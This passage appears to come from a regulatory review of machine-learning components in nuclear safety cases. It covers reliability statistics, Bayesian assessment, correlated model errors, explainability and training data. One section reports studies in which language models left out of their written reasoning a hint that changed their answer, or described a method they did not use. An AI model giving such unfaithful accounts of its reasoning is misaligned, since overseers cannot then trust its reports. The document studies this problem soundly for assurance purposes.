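- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are correct. Here it is 90 out of 270, or 0.33.
- **Recall** is the share of real cracks that the classifier finds. Here it is 90 out of 100, or 0.9.
- **The F-score** combines precision *p* and recall *r* into one number, *F*₁ = 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), which is 0.49 here. A more general version, *F*β = (1 + β²)*pr*/(β²*p* + *r*), treats recall as β times as important as precision. With β = 2, the classifier scores 0.67.

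None of these measures is a pfd. The F-score is not the probability of any event on the plant, so it should not be used in a fault sequence calculation. Precision depends heavily on how common cracks are. If only one weld in a thousand were cracked, the same classifier's precision would fall from 33% to about 5%, even though it would classify each weld exactly as before.

Recall is the classifier metric closest to a probability of failure on demand (pfd). If a "demand" is a cracked weld that the classifier should flag, a recall of 0.9 corresponds to a pfd of 0.1, but only if the test set contains the same mix of easy and difficult cracks as the plant. The analyst also has to decide whether ten pictures of one crack count as one demand or ten, and to add failures of the camera, the lighting and the conventional software.

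Recall also depends on the threshold that developers choose. A classifier typically produces a number between 0 and 1, and it raises an alarm when that number is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold increases recall but also causes more false alarms. Some developers report the area under a curve that covers every possible threshold, but this area is a poor guide to performance at the one threshold in use on the plant.

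In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues propose measuring the probability that a random input is misclassified, which is closer to a pfd. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the chance of a wrong answer in each cell, and weight each estimate by how often those inputs will occur in use. In a simple two-dimensional example, the average over all cells was 0.30%, but the weighted figure was 0.49% because the errors were concentrated where inputs were most common. The ordinary test error was 1.8%. For images, there are far too many cells to examine, so the researchers compressed the images and sampled a limited number of regions. The measure also counts false alarms and missed cracks alike, so a safety analyst would have to calculate it for cracked welds alone.

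Measured by these scores, ordinary performance also falls far short of nuclear targets. ONR's 2021 review found that even the best object detectors rarely achieved precision and recall above 0.9 on a single image. A recall of 0.9 corresponds to a pfd of 10⁻¹, the weakest end of Class 3. Detectors have improved since then, but a Class 2 function would need a recall of at least 0.99 on real defects in real conditions. For many applications, the component won't be reliable enough, whatever statistical method is used to assess it.

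### Counting failure-free tests

For a component that might be good enough, the most direct evidence is a long run of tests without failure. If its true pfd is *p* and the tests are independent, it survives *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have confidence *C* that the pfd is no worse than *p*, the tester needs enough tests to make this probability no greater than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives

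*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up to a whole number. At 95% confidence, a component exactly on the limit would have less than a one in twenty chance of passing.

| Pfd to demonstrate | Place in ONR's scheme | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Weakest end of Class 3 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | Boundary of Classes 3 and 2 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | Boundary of Classes 2 and 1 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
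| 0.0001 | Lowest claim for one computer-based safety system | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Each tenfold reduction in the claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) needs about ten times as many tests. Such testing is feasible for some conventional systems. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes one example, the software in the primary protection system at Sizewell B. The original requirement was a pfd of 10⁻⁴, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the wider safety case found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the simpler hardwired secondary system could support a stronger claim. After the reactor was licensed, testers ran the software through extensive simulated operation, and the results supported 10⁻³ with high confidence.

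Finding enough demands is harder for a weld classifier. A test of recall needs cracked welds. If one weld in a hundred is cracked, somebody has to examine about 30,000 welds to find 299 cracked ones, and about 300,000 to find enough for a pfd of 0.001. The duty holder could manufacture or simulate cracked samples, but it would have to show that they represent real cracks.

A component also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. One with a true pfd of 0.005, half the target of 0.01, gets through 299 tests without failure only 22% of the time. Even one with a true pfd of 0.001 fails at least once in about a quarter of such trials. Testers can allow for failures by planning a longer test. For a target of 0.01, 473 tests are enough if the component fails no more than once, and 628 if it fails no more than twice. This design is more realistic for a learned component,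 but testers have to fix the plan in advance, because they will overstate their confidence if they carry on until the results look good.

### Why learned components strain the assumptions

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that they reflect real operating conditions in the right proportions, that every answer is judged correctly, and that the component installed in the plant is the one that passed. A carefully tested protection system can come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but all four are hard to meet with a learned component.

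Independence is the easiest assumption to violate without noticing. An inspection robot may take hundreds of pictures of one weld, all in the same bad light, and a classifier that misses the crack in the first picture will probably miss it in the next. ONR's 2021 review contains some evidence of this from MOT16, a public set of videos used to compare programs that track pedestrians. The most accurate of the four trackers the review lists missed about 24% of people's appearances in individual frames. If those misses had been independent from frame to frame, the tracker would have lost almost nobody for most of their time on screen, but it lost 21.9% of people for more than four-fifths of that time. It seems to have detected most people fairly consistently and a minority hardly at all.

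Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine how much this matters. They use a model with two parameters, the pfd *x* and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. The chance of passing *n* tests is then

(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹.

The tests are independent when λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another, equals the true pfd, *x*. Suppose a component's true pfd is 0.01, ten times the claimed 0.001, and it is given the 2,995 tests in the table. If the tests are independent, it has practically no chance of passing them all. If 99% of failures are followed by another failure, so that failures come in runs averaging a hundred, it has a 73% chance. The 2,995 tests then provide only about as much evidence as thirty independent ones.

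Salako and Zhao show that an assessor who even slightly doubts that the tests are independent should eventually become less confident as successes accumulate. In their example, the assessor gives a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. The most cautious estimate of confidence in a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 10⁻⁴ rises at first, then falls towards zero. After an extremely long run of successes, it becomes more plausible that the tests were too easy or that the judge was missing failures. The fall to zero depends on the extreme possibility that every failure is followed by another, which a reasonable assessor might rule out. But the general warning is sound, and an inspector should probably ask how many distinct welds, lighting conditions and cameras a large set of images covers.

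Labelling errors also limit how much reliability a test can demonstrate. If specialists mislabel one weld image in a hundred, their labels cannot establish a miss rate of one in a thousand. Testers would need a second method, such as cutting open a sample of the welds.

The component must also stay the same. Retraining produces a new component, so strictly the test count goes back to zero. Adelard goes further in its 2026 report, saying that even an update elsewhere in the system, or a change in the operating environment, can make existing test data inapplicable. Because retraining is easy, developers may also be tempted to retrain until a version passes, a temptation that mostly doesn't arise with conventional software. A component with a pfd of 0.01 has about a 5% chance of passing 299 tests by luck. If developers train twenty such versions and test each one on fresh data, there is a 64%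 chance that at least one will pass. If they submit one that passes, they would need to report the other nineteen attempts in the safety case. Reusing one test set is worse, because developers gradually tune the component to it.

Adelard may be slightly too pessimistic about testing for Class 3, where a few hundred independent demands could support a pfd of 0.01. The pessimism seems justified for stronger claims, unless demands are plentiful and a trustworthy reference can check the answers automatically, as with a network that imitates a physics program. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that very high confidence in any critical system requires a thorough understanding of its internal design as well as testing, and that understanding is not available for a learned component.

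### Conservative Bayesian Inference

Counting tests ignores whatever the duty holder knew about the component beforehand. In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior distribution, which spreads belief over the possible values of the pfd. Each successful test then shifts belief towards the lower values, which make success more likely.

The prior is difficult to specify because few experts could honestly state how likely the pfd is to lie between, say, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵. Bishop and colleagues showed how to manage with a single statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and their method, Conservative Bayesian Inference (CBI), finds the one that gives the highest expected pfd after the tests. This expected pfd is an average over the assessor's remaining uncertainty, and an analyst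 can put it straight into a fault sequence calculation.

If an expert is 90% confident before any tests that a component's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 10⁻⁴ or lower, the worst prior consistent with that belief puts 90% of the probability at a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴ and the other 10% at a pfd of 1, where the component always fails. The expected pfd is then slightly above 0.1, which is too high to be useful. To claim an expected pfd of 10⁻³ without tests, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the pfd is 10⁻⁴ or lower.

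If the component handles 1,000 demands without failure, it cannot be one that always fails, so the pessimist has to put the doubtful 10% somewhere else. A component with a very high pfd would have failed in testing, and one with a very low pfd would do little harm, so the most damaging value lies in between, at about 1.14 × 10⁻³. A component with that pfd has a 32% chance of surviving 1,000 demands.

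The rest is arithmetic:

- The favourable belief starts at 0.9. A pfd of 10⁻⁴ survives the tests with probability 0.905, which gives a weight of 0.814.
- The doubtful belief starts at 0.1 and survives with probability 0.32, which gives a weight of 0.032.
- Scaled to add up to 100%, the weights are 96.2% and 3.8%.
- The expected pfd is 0.962 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.038 × 1.14 × 10⁻³, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

If the assessor is 90% sure that the component has no faults at all, the worst-case expected pfd is lower, at about 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. The 90% is then assigned to a pfd of zero and adds nothing to the expected value. The remaining 10% raises the expected value most when it is placed at a pfd of about 1.04 × 10⁻³, and its weight again falls to 3.8%.

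As the component passes more tests, the worst-case figure keeps falling towards zero if assessors have some belief that the component is fault-free, but it can never fall below 10⁻⁴ if they believe only that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴.

Both results depend heavily on the prior. An assessor who began by treating every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely would have an expected pfd of about 10⁻³ after the same 1,000 tests. Prior confidence of 90% that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ lowers that figure by a factor of about seven, and the same confidence that the component is fault-free lowers it by a factor of about twenty-five. With 50% confidence instead of 90%, the expected pfd would be 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ in the first case and 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ in the second.

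ONR's 2021 review recommends CBI partly because of its "absolute conservatism", which the reviewers connect to the margin required by ERL.4 and to the part of the SAPs that allows precedents when data are missing. The word "absolute" is too strong. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress that the conservatism is relative, because the worst prior changes with the claim, the observations and the statistical model. For example, an analyst who wants the probability of surviving the next 500 demands cannot subtract the worst-case pfd from 1 and raise the result to the power of 500. That probability needs its own calculation, which they provide. Their solution also covers tests in which the software sometimes failed, so it suits learned components better than the original version. But it still assumes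 independent tests, and it does not correct an overconfident prior.

### Where the prior confidence could come from

Bishop and colleagues thought an expert might reasonably believe a program was fault-free if it had very simple functions, a simple design and some formal verification. That belief is hard to justify for an image classifier, because its developers have usually seen it make mistakes. The favourable figure of 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ is therefore unattainable for most learned components. A small network might be an exception if formal verification has covered its whole input range.

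For conventional software, compliance with a strict standard is another source of confidence. Salako and Zhao give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the probability of failure on demand is no greater than 10⁻³, partly because the developers had to meet safety integrity level 3. Nobody has enough experience with standards for training models to infer something similar about a learned component.

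Dong and colleagues suggest drawing the prior knowledge from evidence of robustness, weighted by expected use. This is more promising because this evidence concerns the actual model. But testing small changes to familiar images reveals little about how the model will handle unfamiliar ones. Developers also have to keep the evidence for the prior separate from the later tests, or they will count the same successes twice.

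Operating experience with an earlier system could also support a reliability claim. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, develop bounds for cases in which a system has a record elsewhere or improves on an earlier one. A duty holder might argue that a retrained classifier is at least as good as the version that was in use for three years. This kind of argument can be convincing for conventional software if the change is small and well understood. But a retrained classifier can miss cracks that the old version found, so the claim of improvement needs testing.

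Strigini (2023) proposed studying history to learn how much to doubt claims about different kinds of system, which seems the best long-term answer. If past assessments at "90% confidence" were right only 70% of the time, assessors could use 70%. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong assessments before operation can be, even in industries with thorough and costly checks. Nuclear use of learned components has hardly any such history yet. Until it does, a prior of 90% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻⁴ would be very difficult to defend. A prior of 90% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻² might be defensible for a good component on a narrow task, but CBI could then never produce a figure better than 10⁻².

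### Voting among several models

If one component cannot reach the target, an engineer's natural response is to use several. ONR's 2021 review gives an example with five sensors, each with a recall of 0.9, whose majority verdict counts. If they fail independently, at least three of them detect an object with probability

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991.

The miss rate falls from 10% to under 1%. (The review gives the same figure for precision, which is correct only if half of the inputs contain an object.)

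The reviewers say that this requires evidence of independence, and a small departure from independence can undo much of the gain. Suppose that 5% of objects are of a kind that none of the five sensors can recognise, perhaps because the training data contained no examples. Each sensor still has an overall recall of 0.9, so it must find about 94.7% of the other objects. A majority of the sensors finds 99.9% of those, so overall recall is 0.95 × 0.999, or about 0.95. The miss rate is six times the rate calculated by assuming independence. Adding more sensors with the same blind spot would not raise recall above 0.95.

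Separately written versions of a program may not fail independently, as software engineers found long before modern machine learning. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 versions of one program that students at two universities had written separately. Out of a million test inputs, 1,255 made two or more versions fail. That was far more than independent failures would have produced, because different programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

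Learned models seem to have the same tendency. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos et al., 2020) measured how often image classifiers made errors on the same pictures, beyond the overlap their accuracy would produce by chance. Networks with different internal structures made very similar errors. The overlap between networks and people was only slightly above chance, which suggests that a human inspector may be a more useful second opinion than another network. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined over 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Neither study involved weld inspection, but shared training data and inherently hard cases are likely to cause the same problem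 there.

Adelard notes that developers can create some diversity by changing the order of the training data or by training on different subsets. Every version then needs its own tests. These changes don't remove the more serious common causes of failure, such as incomplete requirements or wrong labels. A better design would combine sensors that use different physical principles, such as a camera and an ultrasonic probe, because a crack hidden by shadow in a photograph may still reflect sound.

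Voting can still help when errors are correlated, and it halves the miss rate in the example with the shared blind spot. But the duty holder cannot calculate the combined miss rate by multiplying the individual rates. ONR takes a similar view in EDR.3, its principle on common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several items at once. Even for a simple system, a claim should generally be no better than one such failure in 100,000 demands, and for a complex or novel system it may have to be as weak as one in 1,000. A group of learned models is both complex and novel. Without good evidence that its members fail differently, the safest course is to test the group as a single component. A claim of 0.001 then needs the same 2,995 independent, failure-free demands as before.

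## What it means to understand a learned component

Testing alone supports only modest reliability claims for most learned components. A duty holder that wants to claim more has to show that it understands the component. FP.4 already requires "effective understanding" of the hazards at a site, and ONR's 2021 review found the same demand in more detailed principles:

- Under MS.2, the organisation needs experts with a detailed, current understanding of how safe its facilities are and how they are designed.
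- Under MS.4, it should understand why actual outcomes differ from intended ones. If a weld classifier misses a crack that later leaks, someone has to find out why.
- Under EHA.5, hazard analysis should make it possible to understand how the facility responds to a hazard. If smoke from a fire drifts in front of a camera, that response includes whatever a learned component does with the smoky images.

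In the 2026 consultation draft of the SAPs, ONR simplified FP.4 so that duty holders need a "suitable and sufficient" safety assessment instead of a comprehensive and systematic one. The draft keeps the phrase "effective understanding" but still does not define it.

### Explaining and predicting

The 2021 reviewers distinguished two kinds of understanding that people often confuse. One is knowing why a component produced an output, which is the aim of explainable AI research. The other is being able to predict the component's output for a given input, which someone could in theory achieve by testing every possible input. The reviewers thought neither was feasible for most commercial AI products.

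Prediction and explanation can each exist without the other. An engineer with a complete table of a component's inputs and outputs could predict everything it does without being able to explain why. An investigator might establish that glare caused a component to miss a crack, but be unable to predict which of the next thousand images will cause the same error. MS.4 is mainly about explanation, and EHA.5 is mainly about prediction.

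In 2026 Adelard listed what a safety justification needs to establish about a learned component: its intended behaviour, the inputs on which it should work, what it does with data unlike its training data, the complete range of its outputs, and how its behaviour may change over time. Everything on the list concerns prediction, which seems the right priority. An analyst who knows the most extreme valve command a network could issue can protect a plant against a wrong one without knowing why the network issued it.

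A component's reasons still matter because they help people predict how it will behave on untested inputs. Adelard gives the example of a medical model that learns to recognise the hospital's name printed on an X-ray, because most of the positive cases came from one hospital. It would score well on test images from the same hospitals and fail elsewhere. A weld classifier could make the same mistake if inspectors had chalked a mark beside each suspect weld before photographing it. Anyone who knew that the classifier relied on the chalk could predict that it would miss defects in unmarked welds.

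### Three levels of understanding

The 2021 reviewers proposed three levels, and suggested that the duty holder justify its choice by the component's autonomy and its importance to safety.

| Level | What the duty holder should know | Example or remark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How reliable the component is in this application, and by what measure; how the method works; whether it goes on learning in service | A sensor learns from operators' feedback on false alarms, so the operators need to know this and have suitable training |
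| 2 | The scope of the training data in detail, and so where the component may be extrapolating; the broad reasons for its decisions | A rover has never trained in snow, so using it there is dangerous; a log records that it chose the fastest route and lists the alternatives |
| 3 | How the component reached past decisions, and would reach hypothetical ones, step by step and with reasons people can follow | Probably beyond most commercial products in 2021 |

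The reviewers' judgment that Levels 1 and 2 were feasible with the technology of the time looks optimistic for Level 2. Developers can record that their data contained no snow, but many start from a model whose original training data they have never seen. The route example is also an easy one, because "fastest route" is the planning program's stated goal and the program can report it accurately. A weld classifier has no such goal for each image, so even a broad reason such as "there is a dark, branching line" would have to come from the same explanation methods that Level 3 depends on.

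For MS.4, the reviewers suggested that a duty holder might partly meet the requirement by establishing what type of failure occurred, such as too little training data or a fault in the surrounding software. This is easier with a pre-trained component because it stays the same. An investigator can remove the glare from the image with the missed crack and run the classifier again to see whether it finds the crack. This experiment on the component itself does not provide a full explanation, but it does provide direct evidence about the failure.

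### The comparison with fracture mechanics

The reviewers did not expect most uses to need fully explainable AI, because safety cases already contain much that few readers understand. Their example was probabilistic fracture mechanics, which engineers use to estimate the chance that a cracked component will break. People can claim to understand a safety case without following that mathematics, so the reviewers thought a "reasonable understanding" of a learned component should be enough.

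The comparison is fair to the readers of a safety case, who range from directors to plant workers. It is weaker when applied to the specialists. In the simplest form of fracture mechanics, an engineer calculates the stress intensity at the tip of a crack as

*K* = *Y*σ√(π*a*),

where *a* is the size of the crack, σ is the stress, and *Y* depends on the shape of the part and the crack. If *K* exceeds the toughness of the metal, the crack is expected to run. The probabilistic version puts distributions in place of the fixed values and calculates how often *K* exceeds the toughness.

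A director may not understand this formula, but an expert does, and it applies to cracks that nobody has tested. If a crack doubles in size and *Y* stays the same, *K* rises by about 41%. No specialist has a comparable formula for how an image classifier's output changes when a crack doubles in size. Most readers rely on an expert's understanding of fracture mechanics, but there may be no expert who understands a large neural network in the same way.

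### The intelligent customer

Licensees often buy equipment that they could not have designed. ONR therefore expects them to be "intelligent customers" (TAG 49, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities*, 2024). An intelligent customer knows when it needs outside work, can specify that work and set suitable standards, supervises it, and can evaluate the result before accepting it. ONR treats this ability as part of a licensee's core safety capability, the knowledge and resources it should keep in-house.

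The 2021 reviewers found these definitions compatible with "black box" systems and saw no need for further clarification. They were right that the duty concerns the work and its result, and that the licensee need not know every internal detail. But a licensee cannot evaluate a weld classifier unless it can judge whether the test images resemble its own welds and whether the supplier chose a sensible measure of performance. It can accept opaque equipment more easily than a supplier that will not disclose how it trained and tested the model, because without that information the licensee can hardly be an intelligent customer.

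Some licensees rely on "responsible designers", which ONR describes as organisations with a formal responsibility for maintaining detailed, specialised knowledge of the systems important to safety. The licensee's own design authority then acts as their intelligent customer. This related arrangement causes more difficulty because it works only if the detailed knowledge exists. The designer of a learned component can know its data, training process and test results in great detail without knowing how it recognises a crack.

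### Whether every critical decision needs an explanation

The 2021 review also records some researchers' stricter view that it is unacceptable to rely on any safety-critical decision by an AI product that cannot explain its reasons. The reviewers inferred that fully autonomous AI might not be mature enough for the most safety-critical systems.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argued against a similar demand for explanations in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still do not fully know why lithium stabilises mood. London concluded that careful evidence that something works can matter more than knowing how it works.

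This answer is good where enough trials are possible, as they may be for a Class 3 component, but it is less persuasive for a claimed probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴. If nobody can run the tests needed to support that claim, the safety case must give some other reason to expect the component to work. ONR (2024) aligned its approach with the government's 2023 principles for AI, which call for "appropriate transparency and explainability". The word "appropriate" leaves room for a stricter demand in critical uses, though an explanation is worth demanding only if it is true.

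### Whether explanations match what the model did

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. Several tests have found that an explanation can be convincing without being faithful.

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested such maps by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. A faithful map should change a great deal, since the network has lost what it learned. Some methods passed this test, but guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when the higher layers were randomised. The method behaved rather like an edge detector. A weld specialist might well trust such a map because it outlines the crack neatly, even though the outline may not reflect what the network learned.

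Other methods divide the credit for an output among the inputs. One of the best known, SHAP, switches each input from its normal value to its actual value, in every possible order, and averages the resulting changes in output. Suppose a pump alarm responds to vibration and temperature, and both are high. If the alarm sounds when *either* is high, whichever input switches first gets all the credit, so each gets one half on average. If it sounds only when *both* are high, whichever switches last gets all the credit, and each again gets one half. SHAP therefore explains both alarms identically, although correcting the vibration would silence only the second. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves more generally that, for many kinds of model, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output will respond to a change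 in an input.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which offers a different kind of explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so a duty holder would have to repeat the test on its own model. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) leaves open whether written reasoning is an explanation or only a form of traceability, but in these tests it was incomplete even as a trace.

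Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have a more ambitious aim. They try to work out the calculation inside the network, then alter part of it to see whether the output changes as they expect. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas first represented "Texas" internally. When they replaced that representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

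These methods need sanity checks too. One popular method breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models with random weights, and the resulting features scored about as well on automated measures of interpretability as those from trained models. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the features show what a model learned.

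The most relevant result for a safety case comes from much smaller networks, trained to pick the largest number in a short list. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues used their understanding of these networks' internal calculation to prove minimum levels of accuracy. A more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. Nobody has done anything similar for a network that reads weld images.

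Adelard holds that an explanation is appropriate only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and that current explainable AI does not meet this standard. It also doubts that models will be able to explain themselves in terms useful to people, because their behaviour comes from data and not from a rich model of the plant. This view is too sweeping as a description of the whole field, since researchers have confirmed some internal explanations by experiment, but it seems about right as a rule for safety cases. An inspector should give no credit to an explanation until somebody has tested the method that produced it on the same component, at least by randomising the component's weights and by changing the supposed cause.

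### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued for avoiding the problem by training models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules. Rudin reasoned that an explanation that doesn't perfectly match a black box is sometimes wrong, while one that does would itself be the model, making the black box unnecessary. One such readable model used a defendant's age, sex and number of previous offences to predict whether they would be arrested again, and was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

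Readable models can also expose mistakes in the data. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a model of pneumonia patients that had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Hospitals had been giving asthmatic patients more intensive care, so fewer of them died. A predictive maintenance model could similarly learn that strong vibration protects a pump, if engineers had always serviced strongly vibrating pumps early. An engineer could spot this rule in a readable model and remove it, but in a neural network it might go unnoticed.

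A common objection to readable models is that they perform worse. Adelard says that decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, may be easier to understand but less effective. Rudin argued that the loss is often small or absent when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as temperatures and pressures. Images are harder, because a single pixel means very little. In *This Looks Like That*, Chaofan Chen and colleagues (2019) built networks that classify birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, and reported a loss of at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. But Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) found that the network's measure of similarity could differ from a person's judgement. They could make a bird's belly match a stored example of a head by changing the picture in ways that people could hardly see.

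A loss of performance is also a loss of safety. If a readable weld classifier finds 87 of 100 cracks and an opaque one finds 90, the duty holder would need a reason to accept three more missed cracks in exchange for readability. The exchange might be worthwhile if readability helps engineers find a blind spot that would otherwise cause more than three missed cracks. For a model that takes a handful of plant measurements as inputs, the duty holder should at least train a readable version and compare the two, because this takes little effort and the opaque version may have no advantage.

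### What each use could require

Every use needs Level 1, even just searching plant documents, because nobody can argue that a component is worth having unless they know how often it is right and whether it will change.

The level of understanding needed for a weld classifier depends on which images a specialist still examines. If the specialist examines every image and the classifier only offers a second opinion, Level 1 may be enough. If the specialist sees only the images the classifier flags, nobody will notice a crack it misses, so the duty holder also needs the detailed knowledge of training data in Level 2. The duty holder could treat the broad reasons in Level 2 as useful but unproven. The same applies to a leak detector that replaces an existing check.

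A learned controller may be able to act by itself within limits that conventional equipment enforces, such as a maximum flow through a pipe. If every output within those limits is safe, knowing why the controller produced a particular output adds little to the safety case. The duty holder needs to understand the limits very well and know enough about the training data to argue that the controller is useful.

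A walk-through of individual decisions, as in Level 3, is a reasonable demand when a component's failure could directly cause serious harm and nothing else would prevent it. A system that shuts down a reactor by itself would be the clearest case. A short list of rules could meet the demand, and perhaps a very small network that researchers have fully analysed could too, although either would still need evidence of its reliability. A large image network cannot currently meet the demand, and a duty holder should not offer saliency maps as a substitute.

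## Training and test data as safety evidence

A duty holder that aims for Level 2 understanding has to know its training data in detail, but the SAPs contain little that would help an inspector judge those data. They discuss data mainly as an input to engineering work, such as measurements for a computer model of the plant or failure records for a reliability estimate. ONR's 2021 review pointed out that training data, by contrast, determine how a learned component behaves. Entering the wrong failure rate for a pump makes a fault analysis wrong but doesn't change how the pump works, whereas a classifier trained on a batch of cracked welds labelled as sound will miss cracks. The reviewers called the lack of guidance on judging training data a regulatory gap and thought it feasible and essential to fill it in the SAPs.

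### From seven principles to three claims

The reviewers proposed seven data principles:

- Training data should be accurate and representative of the intended application.
- People who select or create training data should explicitly consider diversity, historic bias, ethics, privacy and fairness.
- Training and test data should include extra edge cases and rare events.
- Developers should hold personal data securely and not use them to discriminate against anyone.
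- Developers should keep information from the training data out of the test data, because it makes results look too good.
- The duty holder should allow for new routes of attack, such as poisoning or stealing the training data.
- The system should be auditable, with an appropriate log of its data.

Privacy and discrimination matter for a camera that controls access to a site, but hardly at all for one that inspects welds. Two items on the list also conflict, because a data set with extra rare events no longer represents normal operation. The reviewers did not explain how to reconcile them.

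In 2026, Adelard reduced the list to relevance, integrity, and sufficiency with completeness. Engineers already face similar questions when they use a device's operating record in a safety case. Adelard suggested making each principle a claim and dividing it into smaller ones, but left the details to further research. For a weld classifier, they might look like this:

| Principle | Claim | Evidence an inspector could ask for |
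|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The images resemble those the classifier will receive on the plant | The origin of each image; a comparison of materials, weld shapes, lighting and cameras; reasons for using any public or simulated images |
| Integrity | The labels are correct, and nobody has changed the data without a record | Results from cutting open a sample of welds; how often specialists agreed; a log of deletions and corrections |
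| Sufficiency and completeness | The data cover the whole operating domain, including faults, with enough examples of each condition | Counts of separate cracks by type, size and position; results for each group; a test of whether more data would still improve performance; a list of known gaps |

Adelard accepts that no data set will be perfect, so an inspector should be suspicious of a duty holder that has found no gaps in its data. The list of gaps may be the most useful item in the table, because it shows where the classifier will have to extrapolate.

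### Where fault data can come from

A safety function is needed most during plant faults and sensor failures, which make up a tiny fraction of real plant data. Another ten years of good operation would mostly add more normal readings. Ultrasonic inspection has the same problem, since the vast majority of data from the field show nothing of interest, according to EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute.

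Real data from the plant are the most representative, but there are rarely enough of them. Public and commercial data sets can be much larger, and some for computer vision contain millions of labelled images. But their mix of cases will differ from the plant's, and the supplier may not know where all the images came from. A developer can sometimes select a more suitable part of the data set, but that requires knowing what it contains.

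Simulation can produce data on any number of accidents, including some that nobody would cause on purpose. But every simulation simplifies, and nobody can reliably predict how small inaccuracies in the data will affect the trained model. Adelard expects it to be hard to build confidence in a component trained only on simulated data, and considers simulation more useful for filling known gaps. If one program generates the leaks used for both training and testing, a high score may only show that the component has learned to recognise leaks as that program simulates them. The duty holder should keep some real fault records for testing, even if there are only a few.

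Another option is to modify real recordings. In *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019) enlarged a small set of ultrasonic data by digitally inserting flaw signals, called "virtual flaws", into real scans. Instructors had already used the technique to train human inspectors. A network trained on the enlarged data outperformed the human inspectors it was compared with. The technique is a good way to show a network the same crack in many surroundings, but it adds less variety than the number of images suggests because all the virtual flaws come from a limited set of originals.

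### What extra rare events do to the score

Suppose a leak detector for a fuel pond judges one hour of readings at a time and, for simplicity, that each leak lasts one hour. The detector gives a false alarm in 1% of normal hours and detects 99% of large leaks but 60% of small ones. Its developers have data from few real leaks, so they use a test set in which half the hours contain a leak, usually a large one. In service, leaks are rare and mostly small.

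| | Test set | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with a large leak | 900 | 20 |
| Hours with a small leak | 100 | 80 |
| Normal hours | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| Leaks detected | 951 (95%) | 68 (68%) |
| False alarms | 10 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 99% | 6% |

The detector is the same in both columns. Leaks are so rare in service that most of its alarms are false. Operators will soon notice the false alarms, but they may not notice that the detector also misses about a third of the leaks. A duty holder that treated the test result as a probability of failure on demand would claim about 0.05, when the true figure is 0.32.

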